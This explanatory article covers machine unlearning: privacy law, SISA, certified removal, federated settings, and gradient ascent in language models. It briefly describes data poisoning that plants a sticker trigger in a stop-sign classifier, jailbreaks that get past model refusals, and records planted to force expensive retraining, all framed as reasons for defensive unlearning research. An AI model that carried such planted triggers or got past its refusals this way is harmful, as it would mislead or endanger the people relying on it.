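# Machine unlearning: removing data or dangerous capabilities from trained models, and what forgetting costs when many parties train together

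## Why a trained model may need to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer carries the influence of chosen data, or no longer has a chosen ability, without retraining it from the start. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang named the field in 2015. Most of the early work concerned privacy. When a person withdraws their data, the company that trained on it wants a model without that data's influence. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to remove copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Another branch deals with models that many parties, such as hospitals or phone users, train together, and what happens when one of them wants to leave. In all of these settings, unlearning tends to have side effects. The changed model often gets worse at tasks it was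 supposed to keep doing well, and the decline is greater for some users than for others.

### What stays behind after a deletion

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training nudges the weights, a few records at a time, until the formula's outputs fit the data. After training, the model runs without the dataset, so deleting the original records doesn't change its predictions.

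Deleting a person's record from the training data does not remove its effect on a model that has already been trained. Suppose a hospital uses a model with a single weight, which predicts the same length of stay for every new patient. Five past patients stayed 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 days, and training picks the weight with the smallest squared error, which is the mean, 6. The patient who stayed 18 days then asks the hospital to erase her data. The hospital deletes her row, but the weight is still 6, and anyone who knows the other four stays can multiply 6 by 5 and subtract 12 to calculate that she stayed 18 days.

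Her row is the *forget set*, the data the model is meant to lose. The other four rows are the *retain set*, on which the model should perform as well as before. Training on those four rows alone gives a weight of 3. This is the *retrained model*, the one the hospital would have had if she had never been its patient, and it is the standard for correct forgetting.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning in general terms. The training data D consists of a forget set D_f and a retain set D_r, which is everything else. Running the training procedure A on D_r alone gives a retrained model with weights A(D_r). These weights differ somewhat from run to run because training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the records. *Exact unlearning* therefore requires a procedure whose results follow the same probability distribution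 as A(D_r), and agreement with a retrained model on some list of test questions is not enough. *Approximate unlearning* requires only a model that behaves roughly like the retrained one.

With one weight the hospital can skip the retraining, because (5 × 6 − 18) / 4 = 3. A neural network offers no such shortcut. Each training step moves the weights by a small amount that depends on the current record and also on where the weights already stand:

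w_new = w − η · g(w, x)

Here x is the record, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error on x grows fastest) and η is the step size. The record directly affects only one training step, but that step shifts the weights, which slightly changes the gradient at each later step. Subtracting the record's own step therefore leaves its effect on all the later ones.

Retraining from scratch avoids the problem but is expensive, as the next section discusses. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call it generally infeasible for these models because of the amount of data. Outside auditors also can't build a retrained model for comparison, because they don't have access to the proprietary data.

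### Personal data and the right to erasure

The best-established reason for a model to forget data is that someone has a legal right to have it erased. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their data without undue delay. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the grounds for such a demand. They include cases where the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, the person has withdrawn consent, the person has objected and no overriding interest outweighs the objection, or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and some kinds of research.

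None of those grounds mentions models. Whether the right applies to a model's weights depends on whether the weights themselves hold personal data, and in 2024 Europe's national regulators had no common answer. The Irish authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those regulators together. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the board said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in mathematical form, even when nobody designed the model to reveal it.

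So a developer cannot assume that training makes data anonymous. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it, or obtaining that data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The one-weight hospital model would fail this test if an outsider could plausibly know the other four stays. A model that only a company's employees can reach may face a less strict examination than one that anyone can download.

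If a model is not anonymous and its developer trained it on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may impose a fine or order the developer to erase the offending part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The EDPB mentioned retraining as a remedy that the regulator could consider when judging proportionality. Its opinion lists unlearning by name among the measures that developers might adopt beyond their legal duties. People could report that a model has memorised their data, and the developer could then try unlearning techniques. The opinion does not treat unlearning as an accepted way of complying with Article 17. However, it gives developers a strong motive to make unlearning work, because a model that has become anonymous falls outside the GDPR in its later operation, even if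 its training was unlawful. The developer has to demonstrate that anonymity, and removing one person's records does not show that everybody else's cannot be obtained from the model.

Enforcement against language models has been patchy. Xu and colleagues report that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, and that a court later overturned the decision.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to have businesses delete personal information about them. In September 2024 the governor signed AB 1008, an amendment under which this information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information" (Francis, Do and Gray, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025 (EPIC, *California Legislative Session Roundup*).

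People disagreed over whether this changed anything. Mahoney (2024), of the state's privacy agency, wrote in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* that the bill underscored existing law. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, asked for a veto of what it saw as a new burden. Its letter called it inaccurate and misleading to treat an AI system as a format of personal data, and complained that the bill did not define "AI systems".

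An earlier version of the bill, which appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*, named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". In the final text, the definition depends on what a system can output. This change affects decisions about how much to delete, because a company could argue that a filter which reliably blocks a person's details takes its system outside the definition, even though the details are still in the weights. Francis and colleagues warned that the bill itself leaves ambiguities for language models.

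American regulators have meanwhile required a company to delete entire models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used images from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC's order required it to delete the departed users' photos, the numerical face descriptions it had made without users' consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Because the order covered whole models, nobody had to work out how much any one photo had contributed to them. Unlearning is attractive to companies largely because the alternative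 can be deleting the whole model.

European law may soon change again. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and related laws, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the reasoning in the EDPB's opinion would still hold. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position would let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", but people would keep a right to object.

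Sensitive data, such as health records, would get a stricter rule. Developers could not deliberately collect it for training and would have to delete any they find in their data. If deletion is technically impossible, they would have to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This fallback would make suppression a lawful substitute for removal where removal is hard, and it might weaken the incentive to get better at removal. None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, with negotiations between the institutions to follow.

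### Copyright, bad data and dangerous knowledge

Copyright holders may also want a model to forget their work, since language models can reproduce passages from their training data. Xu and colleagues note that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using their articles without permission. A publisher who wins such a case, or a developer who wants to avoid one, has to decide what the model should forget. Qiu and colleagues distinguish requests to remove samples, which are particular stretches of text, from requests to remove entities, which cover everything the model has learned about a person, a book or an abstract thing such as a bias. For a novel, a sample request might cover the text of the third chapter, while an entity request would cover the whole novel, including its characters and plot. The entity request is much harder to fulfill because the model has also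 learned about the novel from reviews, fan pages and school essays.

A company may want its model to forget bad data even when nobody outside has objected to it. Labels turn out to be wrong, or facts go out of date. An attacker may also have poisoned the training set, for instance by adding pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker and the label "speed limit", so that the trained classifier misreads any stop sign that carries the sticker. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes repairing such damage among the things unlearning can help with. Unlike in the privacy case, the owner wants the model to get better, and will judge the result by whether the stickers still fool the classifier. The owner has often found only some of the poisoned records, so the forget set is incomplete.

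The last reason, which brought unlearning into AI safety, is that a language model trained on a lot of biology, chemistry and computer security may be able to help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Developers usually train the model to refuse such requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and people keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusals. If the knowledge were removed, a jailbreak couldn't expose it. A later section covers the benchmarks of hazardous questions that researchers have built to measure how close existing methods come to removing it.

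### Removing data and removing a capability

The patient in the hospital example asked for a record to be removed, while someone who wants a model that cannot help with nerve agents is asking for a capability to be removed, whichever records it came from. Both requests are called unlearning, and the same algorithms often serve both. But matching a model retrained without the data counts as success only for the first request. A developer could find every document about nerve agents, retrain without them, and still get a model that works out a good part of the answer from ordinary chemistry.

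Barez and colleagues argue against relying on unlearning for safety, mainly because a model that has lost dangerous facts may still combine the harmless ones it retains into a dangerous ability. They distinguish capabilities from knowledge, which in their usage is a fact or pattern learned in training and is fairly local. A capability arises when the model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, so it is spread more widely through the parameters and cannot be traced to a list of training examples. In their examples, a model pieces together a chemical synthesis route from retained chemistry and a security exploit from basic programming concepts.

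Deleting the underlying knowledge as well would remove what chemists and programmers use the model for. Exploiting a vulnerability and patching it, for example, require the same understanding. Barez and colleagues add that removing this knowledge can weaken the model's own safeguards, because the model may then fail to detect vulnerabilities, including in code it writes.

Removing a capability is also harder to test. Testers can finish checking whether a model reproduces certain documents, but not whether it can reach a capability by any route, because they would have to think of every route first. The paper therefore ranks what might be removed from easiest to hardest: specific training records, general knowledge that many records share, knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking, and abilities that come from several basic skills working together. Privacy requests are near the easy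 end, and the paper calls privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning.

The argument that a model may rebuild a deleted capability is conceptual. The paper surveys other people's experiments and reports none of its own, so it doesn't establish how often this happens or how much of the capability returns. The answer probably varies with the subject. Writing an exploit mostly requires reasoning from things every programmer knows, so the worry looks well founded there. Some laboratory work, however, depends on details that people discovered only by trial and error. A model can't deduce these from general chemistry, so deleting them could hold it back. The argument gets stronger as models get better at reasoning, which would make deletion a weaker safeguard.

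The other half of the claim, that unlearning is workable for privacy, also needs qualifying. It holds best when the request points to identifiable records, such as a row in a hospital table. A person who asks a chatbot's maker to forget them usually cannot point to any. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, this is an entity request, some way up the ladder. Xu and colleagues stress that a fact in a language model may come from records that nobody has identified, and that a forget set put together for convenience can miss some of them. Barez and colleagues themselves concede that the law assumes data are either deleted or not, while current tests of a model give only probabilities.

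A deployed chatbot may also draw on a search index, a cache and a stored memory of past conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that any of these can still hold an item the model has unlearned and feed it back to the model. A successful test on the model alone therefore does not show that the company has met the request.

### When many parties train one model

So far one organisation has held all the data. In *federated learning* the data stay where they are. Each participant, called a *client*, trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. The clients may be millions of phones that improve a keyboard's suggestions, or a handful of hospitals or banks that may not show one another their files. The goal is a set of weights w that makes this sum as small as possible:

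F(w) = Σ p_i f_i(w)

Here f_i(w) is the model's average error on client i's data, and p_i is client i's weight in the total. The weights add up to 1, and p_i is usually the client's share of all the records.

Three hospitals train the one-number model from before. Hospital A has 600 patients with a mean stay of 4 days, hospital B has 300 with a mean of 6, and hospital C, a rehabilitation clinic, has 100 with a mean of 20. Their shares of the patients, p, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the shared prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.2 days.

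The server does not have the three means, so it approaches their weighted average in rounds. It first sends every hospital the current model, say w = 0. Each hospital then trains briefly on its own patients; suppose this moves the model halfway to that hospital's mean. A gets 2, B gets 3 and C gets 10, and they send these results back. The server averages them with the weights p_i, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.1, and the next round starts from w = 3.1. Federated averaging, the standard method that Google researchers introduced, works this way with millions of model weights instead of one.

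After the second round, the model is at 4.65, and C wants to leave and have its influence removed. Suppose the server has logged every update. It deletes C's two updates, raises A's share to two thirds and B's to one third, and adds up the remaining updates.

| | All three hospitals | C's updates struck out afterwards | A and B alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 3.10 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
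| After round 2 | 4.65 | 3.12 | 3.50 |

The corrected model is at 3.12, whereas a retrained model would be at 3.50. The gap comes from the updates that A and B sent in the second round. They started from a model at 3.1, which C had already raised, so their updates increased it by less than they would have without C. Each training step again depends on earlier ones, but here C's influence remains in updates from other parties. In this toy case, a few more rounds without C would bring the model to 4.67, the right answer for A and B, regardless of what happened before. A neural network, by contrast, can settle on many different solutions, and its training history helps determine which one it reaches.

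Removing a client is harder in practice than removing the single patient. The server has never seen C's records, so it has no forget set, and the retain set is scattered among clients who may be offline or may also have left. Retraining would require all of them to return and repeat the work. Many systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum, which protects privacy during training but prevents the server from isolating C's updates and removing them. The server has also sent the shared model to the participants in every round, so A and B may have old copies that still contain C's influence. Later sections describe methods for removing a client under these constraints.

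Removing a single patient among thousands rarely changes a model much, but a client can be the only source of a whole kind of data, as the rehabilitation clinic C is for long stays. Clients' data often differ this way, which is called *data heterogeneity*. Without C, the best prediction for the remaining patients drops from 6.2 days to 4.67. Most of them get a more accurate forecast, but the few at A and B who need long rehabilitation get a less accurate one, though neither they nor their hospitals asked for any data to be forgotten.

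## Retraining and provable removal

Retraining from scratch on the retain set makes a model forget correctly by definition, but it is slow and expensive. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues wrote in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021) that training a modern model may take weeks and use resources worth millions, and the largest models are much bigger now. A company could save money by retraining once for each batch of deletion requests, but the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, and the old model stays in use while requests accumulate. The company also has to keep the whole training set for as long as it might need to retrain, but privacy rules may limit how long it can hold raw personal data.

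Researchers have tried to avoid retraining the whole model in two ways. One is to arrange training in advance so that each deletion affects only part of it. The other is to change the finished model directly and prove that the result is close enough to a retrained one.

### SISA: retraining only the part that saw the record

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, took the first approach. They called their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Leaving slices aside for a moment, it works like this:

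1. Split the training data at random into S parts, called shards, so that each record is in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can influence only the model trained on its own shard.
3. To make a prediction, run all S models and take a majority vote.
4. When somebody asks for deletion, find the shard with their record, take the record out and retrain that one model.

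This is exact unlearning because the other models never saw the record. The result is equivalent to retraining a group of S models without the record, but a single model trained on all the remaining data might be more accurate.

With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. Ten deletions at random places affect about 40% of the shards on average, because the chance that all ten miss a given shard is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Sixty deletions affect about 95%, so retraining only those shards saves little compared with starting again. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the savings from sharding disappear at around three requests per shard.

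Dividing each shard into slices saves some more time. With ten slices, for example, the developer trains first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If the deleted record was in slice 8, retraining can restart from the copy saved before slice 8 was added. The late stages use the most data and nearly always have to run again, so slicing alone makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average. Slicing requires extra storage but doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as the developer adjusts the number of passes over the data.

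The experiments used small image and shopping datasets, and ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing 8 records from a model of shopping habits was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 pictures from a classifier of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, removing 39 photographs was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell much more. A single network had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.87% of the photographs, while the sharded version averaged about 16 points less. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the gap to just under 12 points.

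Accuracy falls because each model trains on so little data. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so each of 20 shards has only about 64. Small classes lose more accuracy, as a later section explains. Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting every model from a network already trained on public data. When they adapted such a network to a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes, using ten shards, accuracy on the first guess fell by about 4 points. But the scheme doesn't cover the public data, so deleting any of it would mean retraining everything. Large language models get most of their knowledge from this first stage of training, so the method is of little use to someone whose blog post was included in that stage.

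*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee of exact removal holds only if deletion requests don't depend on what the models have already output. Suppose people ask for their records to be deleted because they noticed the system repeating their details. Whose details it repeats depends partly on how the data was randomly split into shards, so the remaining records carry traces of the old split that a fresh split would not have. The paper extends its deletion guarantees to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another, so that a record may be in several shards or none.

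### What a certificate promises

SISA has to be in place before training starts. *Certified unlearning* can work with a single model. It changes the weights and comes with a proven limit on how well anyone could tell the result from a retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced the idea. Let M be the removal procedure, and let D, D_f, D_r and A be, as before, the training data, the forget set, the retain set and the training procedure. The removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set W of possible models,

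Pr[M(A(D), D_f) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ W] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. W can be any property that an observer might check, such as "predicts a stay of more than five days". If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. A small ε allows the probabilities to differ by a small factor, and δ is a small extra allowance, for example 1 in 10,000.

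How much protection this gives depends on ε. Suppose a retrained model has some property in half of all training runs. With ε = 0.1, the unlearned model has it in between 45% and 55% of runs. With ε = 1, which Guo and colleagues used in several experiments, the range is 18% to 82%, which still limits how much the two models can differ, but calling them "indistinguishable" would overstate the guarantee.

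Guo and colleagues show that requiring the new weights to be close to the retrained ones is not enough, because even a tiny difference can reveal that someone's data was used. Suppose a linear model has one weight per diagnosis, and training leaves the weight at exactly 0 for any diagnosis absent from the data. If the unlearned model has a weight of 0.001 for a rare disease, where the retrained model has 0, the difference reveals that a patient with that disease was in the original data. Random noise can hide such a trace, which is why the definition is stated in terms of probabilities.

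The inequality comes from *differential privacy*, a way of training in which adding or removing any single record barely changes the distribution of the finished model. The owner of such a model can answer a deletion request without changing the model. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the record still has some influence, when the person asked for it to have none. A more practical problem is that training has to hide every record in advance, and the noise this requires usually reduces accuracy a lot. Certified unlearning can preserve more accuracy because it only has to hide the records being deleted.

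### A Newton step, then noise

Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues both built their methods around a *Newton step*, a standard move in optimization. Picture the training error as a bowl, with the trained weights ŵ at its lowest point. Deleting records changes the shape of the bowl and moves the lowest point. The Newton step estimates the new position from the slope and the curvature at the old one:

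w̄ = ŵ + (1/(n − m)) · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇f(ŵ, z)

Here n is the number of training records, m is the number deleted, and the sum runs over the deleted records z. ∇f(ŵ, z) is the gradient of the error on z, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average error on the retain set. The retained records' gradients don't appear because ŵ minimizes the error on the full training set, where all the gradients add up to zero, so the deleted records' gradients determine the sum of the rest.

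The one-weight hospital model from the previous section had a weight of 6 after training on five stays, including the departing patient's stay of 18 days. With the squared error (w − 18)², her gradient is 2 × (6 − 18) = −24, and the curvature is 2. The step gives 6 + (1/4) × (1/2) × (−24) = 3, exactly the retrained weight.

It comes out exactly because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. With other errors the curvature changes along the way, and the step lands slightly off. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the distance to the retrained weights is at most

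2ML²m² / (λ³n²)

where L is the largest possible gradient, M limits how quickly the curvature can change, and λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. What matters most here is the factor (m/n)². Deleting 1% of the records can move the lowest point by something on the order of 1%, but the step misses it by only about a hundredth of that.

An observer could still learn something from the small remaining distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, so the last stage adds random noise to every weight. The noise's standard deviation is the upper bound on that distance multiplied by √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, or about 4.3 times the bound when ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000. The retrained model in the comparison gets the same noise, so the two distributions of possible models overlap widely.

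Guo and colleagues add the noise during training, as a random linear term in the error being minimized. Each removal then adds its error bound to a running total, and once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the owner has to retrain. The noise therefore lowers accuracy before anyone has asked for a deletion. In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a model that could support more than 10,000 removals had an accuracy of 83.3%, against 88.6% for an ordinary one. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

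That certificate covers only a set of linear classifiers, trained on features that a large network had extracted from the photographs. It does not cover the data used to train that network, mostly a billion Instagram images. When no public data are available, Guo and colleagues suggest training the feature network with differential privacy and using certified removal only on the last layer. With ε at about 0.1, this reached 71.2% accuracy on pictures of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

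### How many records can leave

A certificate says nothing about whether the model is still any good. Sekhari and colleagues therefore defined the *deletion capacity* of a method as the largest number of records it can remove while the expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable:

max m such that E[ max F(w̃) − F* ] ≤ 0.01

F(w̃) is the error of the unlearned model on new data, and F* is the lowest possible error. The inner maximum is over all forget sets of up to m records, so the limit must hold even if the worst possible combination of people leaves.

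Even perfect unlearning can remove only a limited amount of data before the model becomes inaccurate. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. If 100 of the heads are deleted, the retrained model's estimate is 400/900, or 44%, although the true rate is still 50%. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and keep the model accurate, even with access to all the retained data.

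Many methods fall far short of that because of noise. Noise in each of d weights adds up to a total displacement proportional to √d. Differential privacy has to hide the full effect of m records, which is proportional to m/n, so the displacement is about √d · m/n. It stays below a fixed limit as long as m is below about n/√d. After a Newton step the noise only has to hide the miss, which is proportional to (m/n)², and so m can go up to about n/d^(1/4). For a million training records, and ignoring constants, the capacities are:

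| Number of weights, d | Differential privacy, n/√d | Newton step, n/d^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for differential privacy, so better analysis won't improve the figures in that column. The method in the Newton column is hard to use in practice because the Hessian has d² entries, which is 100 million in the first row and 10 quadrillion in the second. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) presents a method that avoids the Hessian, and its analysis gives a higher deletion capacity than earlier work.

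### Typical and unusual records

Capacity doesn't have to shrink as models grow. In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) analysed an even simpler procedure, which continues ordinary training from the trained weights on the retain set until they are very close to the new minimum of the loss, then adds a little noise. They measured how close the result was to a retrained model with a different but related formula, the Rényi divergence.

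They prove that this method can delete a constant fraction of the training set, regardless of how many weights the model has, if the training records come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on. This holds even for the worst possible choice of records to delete. The running time grows only with the logarithm of the fraction deleted. The result answered a question that Sekhari and colleagues had left open, but unlike their method, this one needs the retained records at deletion time.

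Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found a mistake in the original proof. It treated the slope of the true error as zero at the weights that minimise the error on the retained sample, but the true error usually reaches its minimum at different weights. Allouah and colleagues have since published a corrected version. Only the constants in the statement changed, and the result still holds for a constant fraction.

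Regehr and colleagues also asked how accurate any certified method could possibly be. For errors shaped like a smooth bowl, they show that the best achievable excess error is, up to a factor that depends on the bowl's shape,

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

The first term is the ordinary error from learning from a finite sample, and the second is the penalty for forgetting. Retraining from scratch has a penalty of (m/n)², and the exponential factor limits how far any other method could reduce it. At useful settings the possible reduction is tiny. With ε = 1 and d = 10,000, the factor is 0.9998, so the penalty could fall by at most 0.02%. A substantial reduction requires ε well above d, but even ε = 10,000 lets probabilities differ by a factor of e^10,000, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. For models of this kind, unlearning can therefore save computing time, but it won't produce a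 noticeably more accurate model than retraining.

Unusual records are harder to unlearn. Suppose a clerk at the hospital typed 18,000 days instead of 18. The trained weight is then 3,602, but the correct weight after deletion is still 3, so continuing from 3,602 is slower than starting again from 0. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single bad record can push the trained weights arbitrarily far from the correct ones, so that unlearning takes longer than retraining. Guo and colleagues saw a mild form of this with handwritten digits, where oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove. Attackers can exploit this by planting records whose deletion forces a retraining that takes a lot of computation.

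The proposed remedy is to limit the influence of outliers during the original training. At each step, and for each weight separately, the developer drops the f largest and f smallest gradients and averages the rest. If the hospital drops one at each end, it trains on stays of 3, 3 and 4 days and gets a weight of 3.33, which is close to the 3 that unlearning must reach. Allouah and colleagues prove that unlearning time then no longer depends on how unusual the deleted records are, provided they make up at most a third of the data (less for some error functions). In a test on 1,000 synthetic records, the ordinary method could be ten times slower.

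This makes the model discount rare cases for everyone who uses it, even before the first deletion. The hospital's weight would be 3.33 whether the 18-day record was a typing error or a real patient's stay.

### What the owner has to remember

All these methods need information beyond the model and the forget set. The hospital could correct its weight with (5 × 6 − 18) / 4 only because it knew there were five patients. If the data had been three stays of 0, 0 and 18 days, the trained weight would also have been 6, but the correct weight after the deletion would have been 0 instead of 3.

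Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) generalize this observation in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. Different datasets can produce the same trained model yet require different models after the same deletion, so a procedure that is given only the model and the forget set cannot always match retraining. They also prove lower bounds on how much a model must memorize about its training data to handle arbitrary deletion requests this way. Models built to forget on demand may therefore have to retain more about people than ordinary models do, which is a privacy concern.

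Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, take the opposite approach and store less. The usual definition of unlearning protects against an attacker who may know every retained record. They consider such an attacker unrealistic and protect only against one who breaks in and sees what the system has stored. Their exact method for linear classification trains on a selected part of the data, so there is less to protect and less to update when someone leaves. The two results are compatible, because Radić and colleagues are concerned with systems that discard information about records that shaped the model, whereas a record that a selective system never used has had little chance to shape it. But the weaker guarantee depends on the attacker having no other source of data, and a hospital's former patients may well be in another database.

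### Why the proofs don't carry over to large networks

Most of these theorems assume that the error is *strongly convex*, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and a curvature of at least some positive λ in every direction. Many also limit how steep the bowl is and how fast its curvature changes. Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions, if necessary with a small penalty on large weights, but neural networks don't.

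A neural network's error surface has many valleys, so a retrained network may end up in a different one from the original, and there is no single target for the Newton step. In directions where the surface is flat or curves downwards, the step can move the weights uphill. The distance bound also has λ³ in the denominator, so if the flattest direction is half as curved, the method needs eight times as much noise. At λ = 0 the bound is useless.

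Some of the conditions for provable removal are stricter than necessary. The main theorem of Allouah and colleagues requires the loss to have a unique minimum but not to be convex (bowl-shaped), so it covers a few non-convex problems, such as filling in missing film ratings in a table. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when the number of model weights p grows along with the data, the error is proportional to 1/p^0.5 after one Newton step and 1/p^1.5 after two, so a second step is worth taking. However, its experiments use logistic regression, whose loss is still convex.

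For neural networks themselves, one fix is *damping*. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 version by Zhang and colleagues, who add a constant to the curvature in every direction before taking the Newton step. With a constant of 3, a direction with curvature −1 is treated as having curvature 2, which keeps the step well behaved. But a larger constant also shortens the step, so the weights stay closer to the old model and more of the deleted data's influence has to be masked with noise.

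The other approach, *noisy fine-tuning*, drops the Newton step. The developer keeps training the old model on the retain set while adding random noise, until a model that once saw the forget set is hard to distinguish from one that never did. The proof relies on the noise and doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that existing certified methods for non-convex models typically work this way. A later section describes a certified method for parties that train together without a central server.

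The noise damages the network, and further training has to repair it. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to limit the damage by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. Its certificate covers all the weights and does not require the loss to be convex or to have a unique minimum. The practical competitors it names are methods without guarantees for image classifiers, which are far from the scale of a language model with billions of weights.

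Convexity is no longer a strict requirement for provable removal, as it was in 2019 when Guo and colleagues listed non-convex models as unsupported, but the guarantee still reduces accuracy. For convex (bowl-shaped) error functions, researchers now know approximately the smallest drop in accuracy that any method could achieve. Regehr and colleagues leave the same question open for non-convex training, so a developer who loses ten points of accuracy by certifying removal cannot yet tell whether a better method would avoid the loss.

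## Making a trained language model forget

No certified unlearning method works at the scale of a chatbot, so developers who want a language model to forget something usually train the finished model a little further, with an objective meant to damage one kind of knowledge and spare the rest.

A language model reads a text x and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of a whole answer y. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that π(y|x) is high for the training texts. Most unlearning methods adjust them to minimize a sum of two terms:

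L = L_forget(forget set) + λ · L_retain(retain set)

Here λ sets the weight of the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the first term. Xu and colleagues note that a developer without access to the retained data must find a substitute or drop the second term.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. It needs only the forget set, and its forget loss is the average log-probability of the text to be forgotten:

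L_GA = E[log π(y|x)]

Each step makes that text a little less likely, but used alone, the method soon wrecks the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse and trace it to the loss, which is the logarithm of the answer's probability and so has no lowest value. The loss is −4.6 when the probability is 1 in 100 and −13.8 when it is 1 in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability shrinks.

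Gradient ascent also keeps making large updates to the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. In a simple classifier, the size of the update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Ordinary training moves p toward 1, so the updates shrink as the model learns, whereas gradient ascent moves p toward 0, so they grow to full strength and stay there. The model uses the same weights for grammar and everything else it knows, so that knowledge deteriorates too.

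Zhang and colleagues observed the collapse on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model, in this case Llama-2-7B-chat, on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, researchers can produce a proper retrained model by training the original Llama-2-7B-chat only on the authors to be kept. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to right and wrong answers, and a value above 0.05 counts as success. *Model utility* combines scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

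When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the best step came, which makes it hard for a developer to stop training at the right time.

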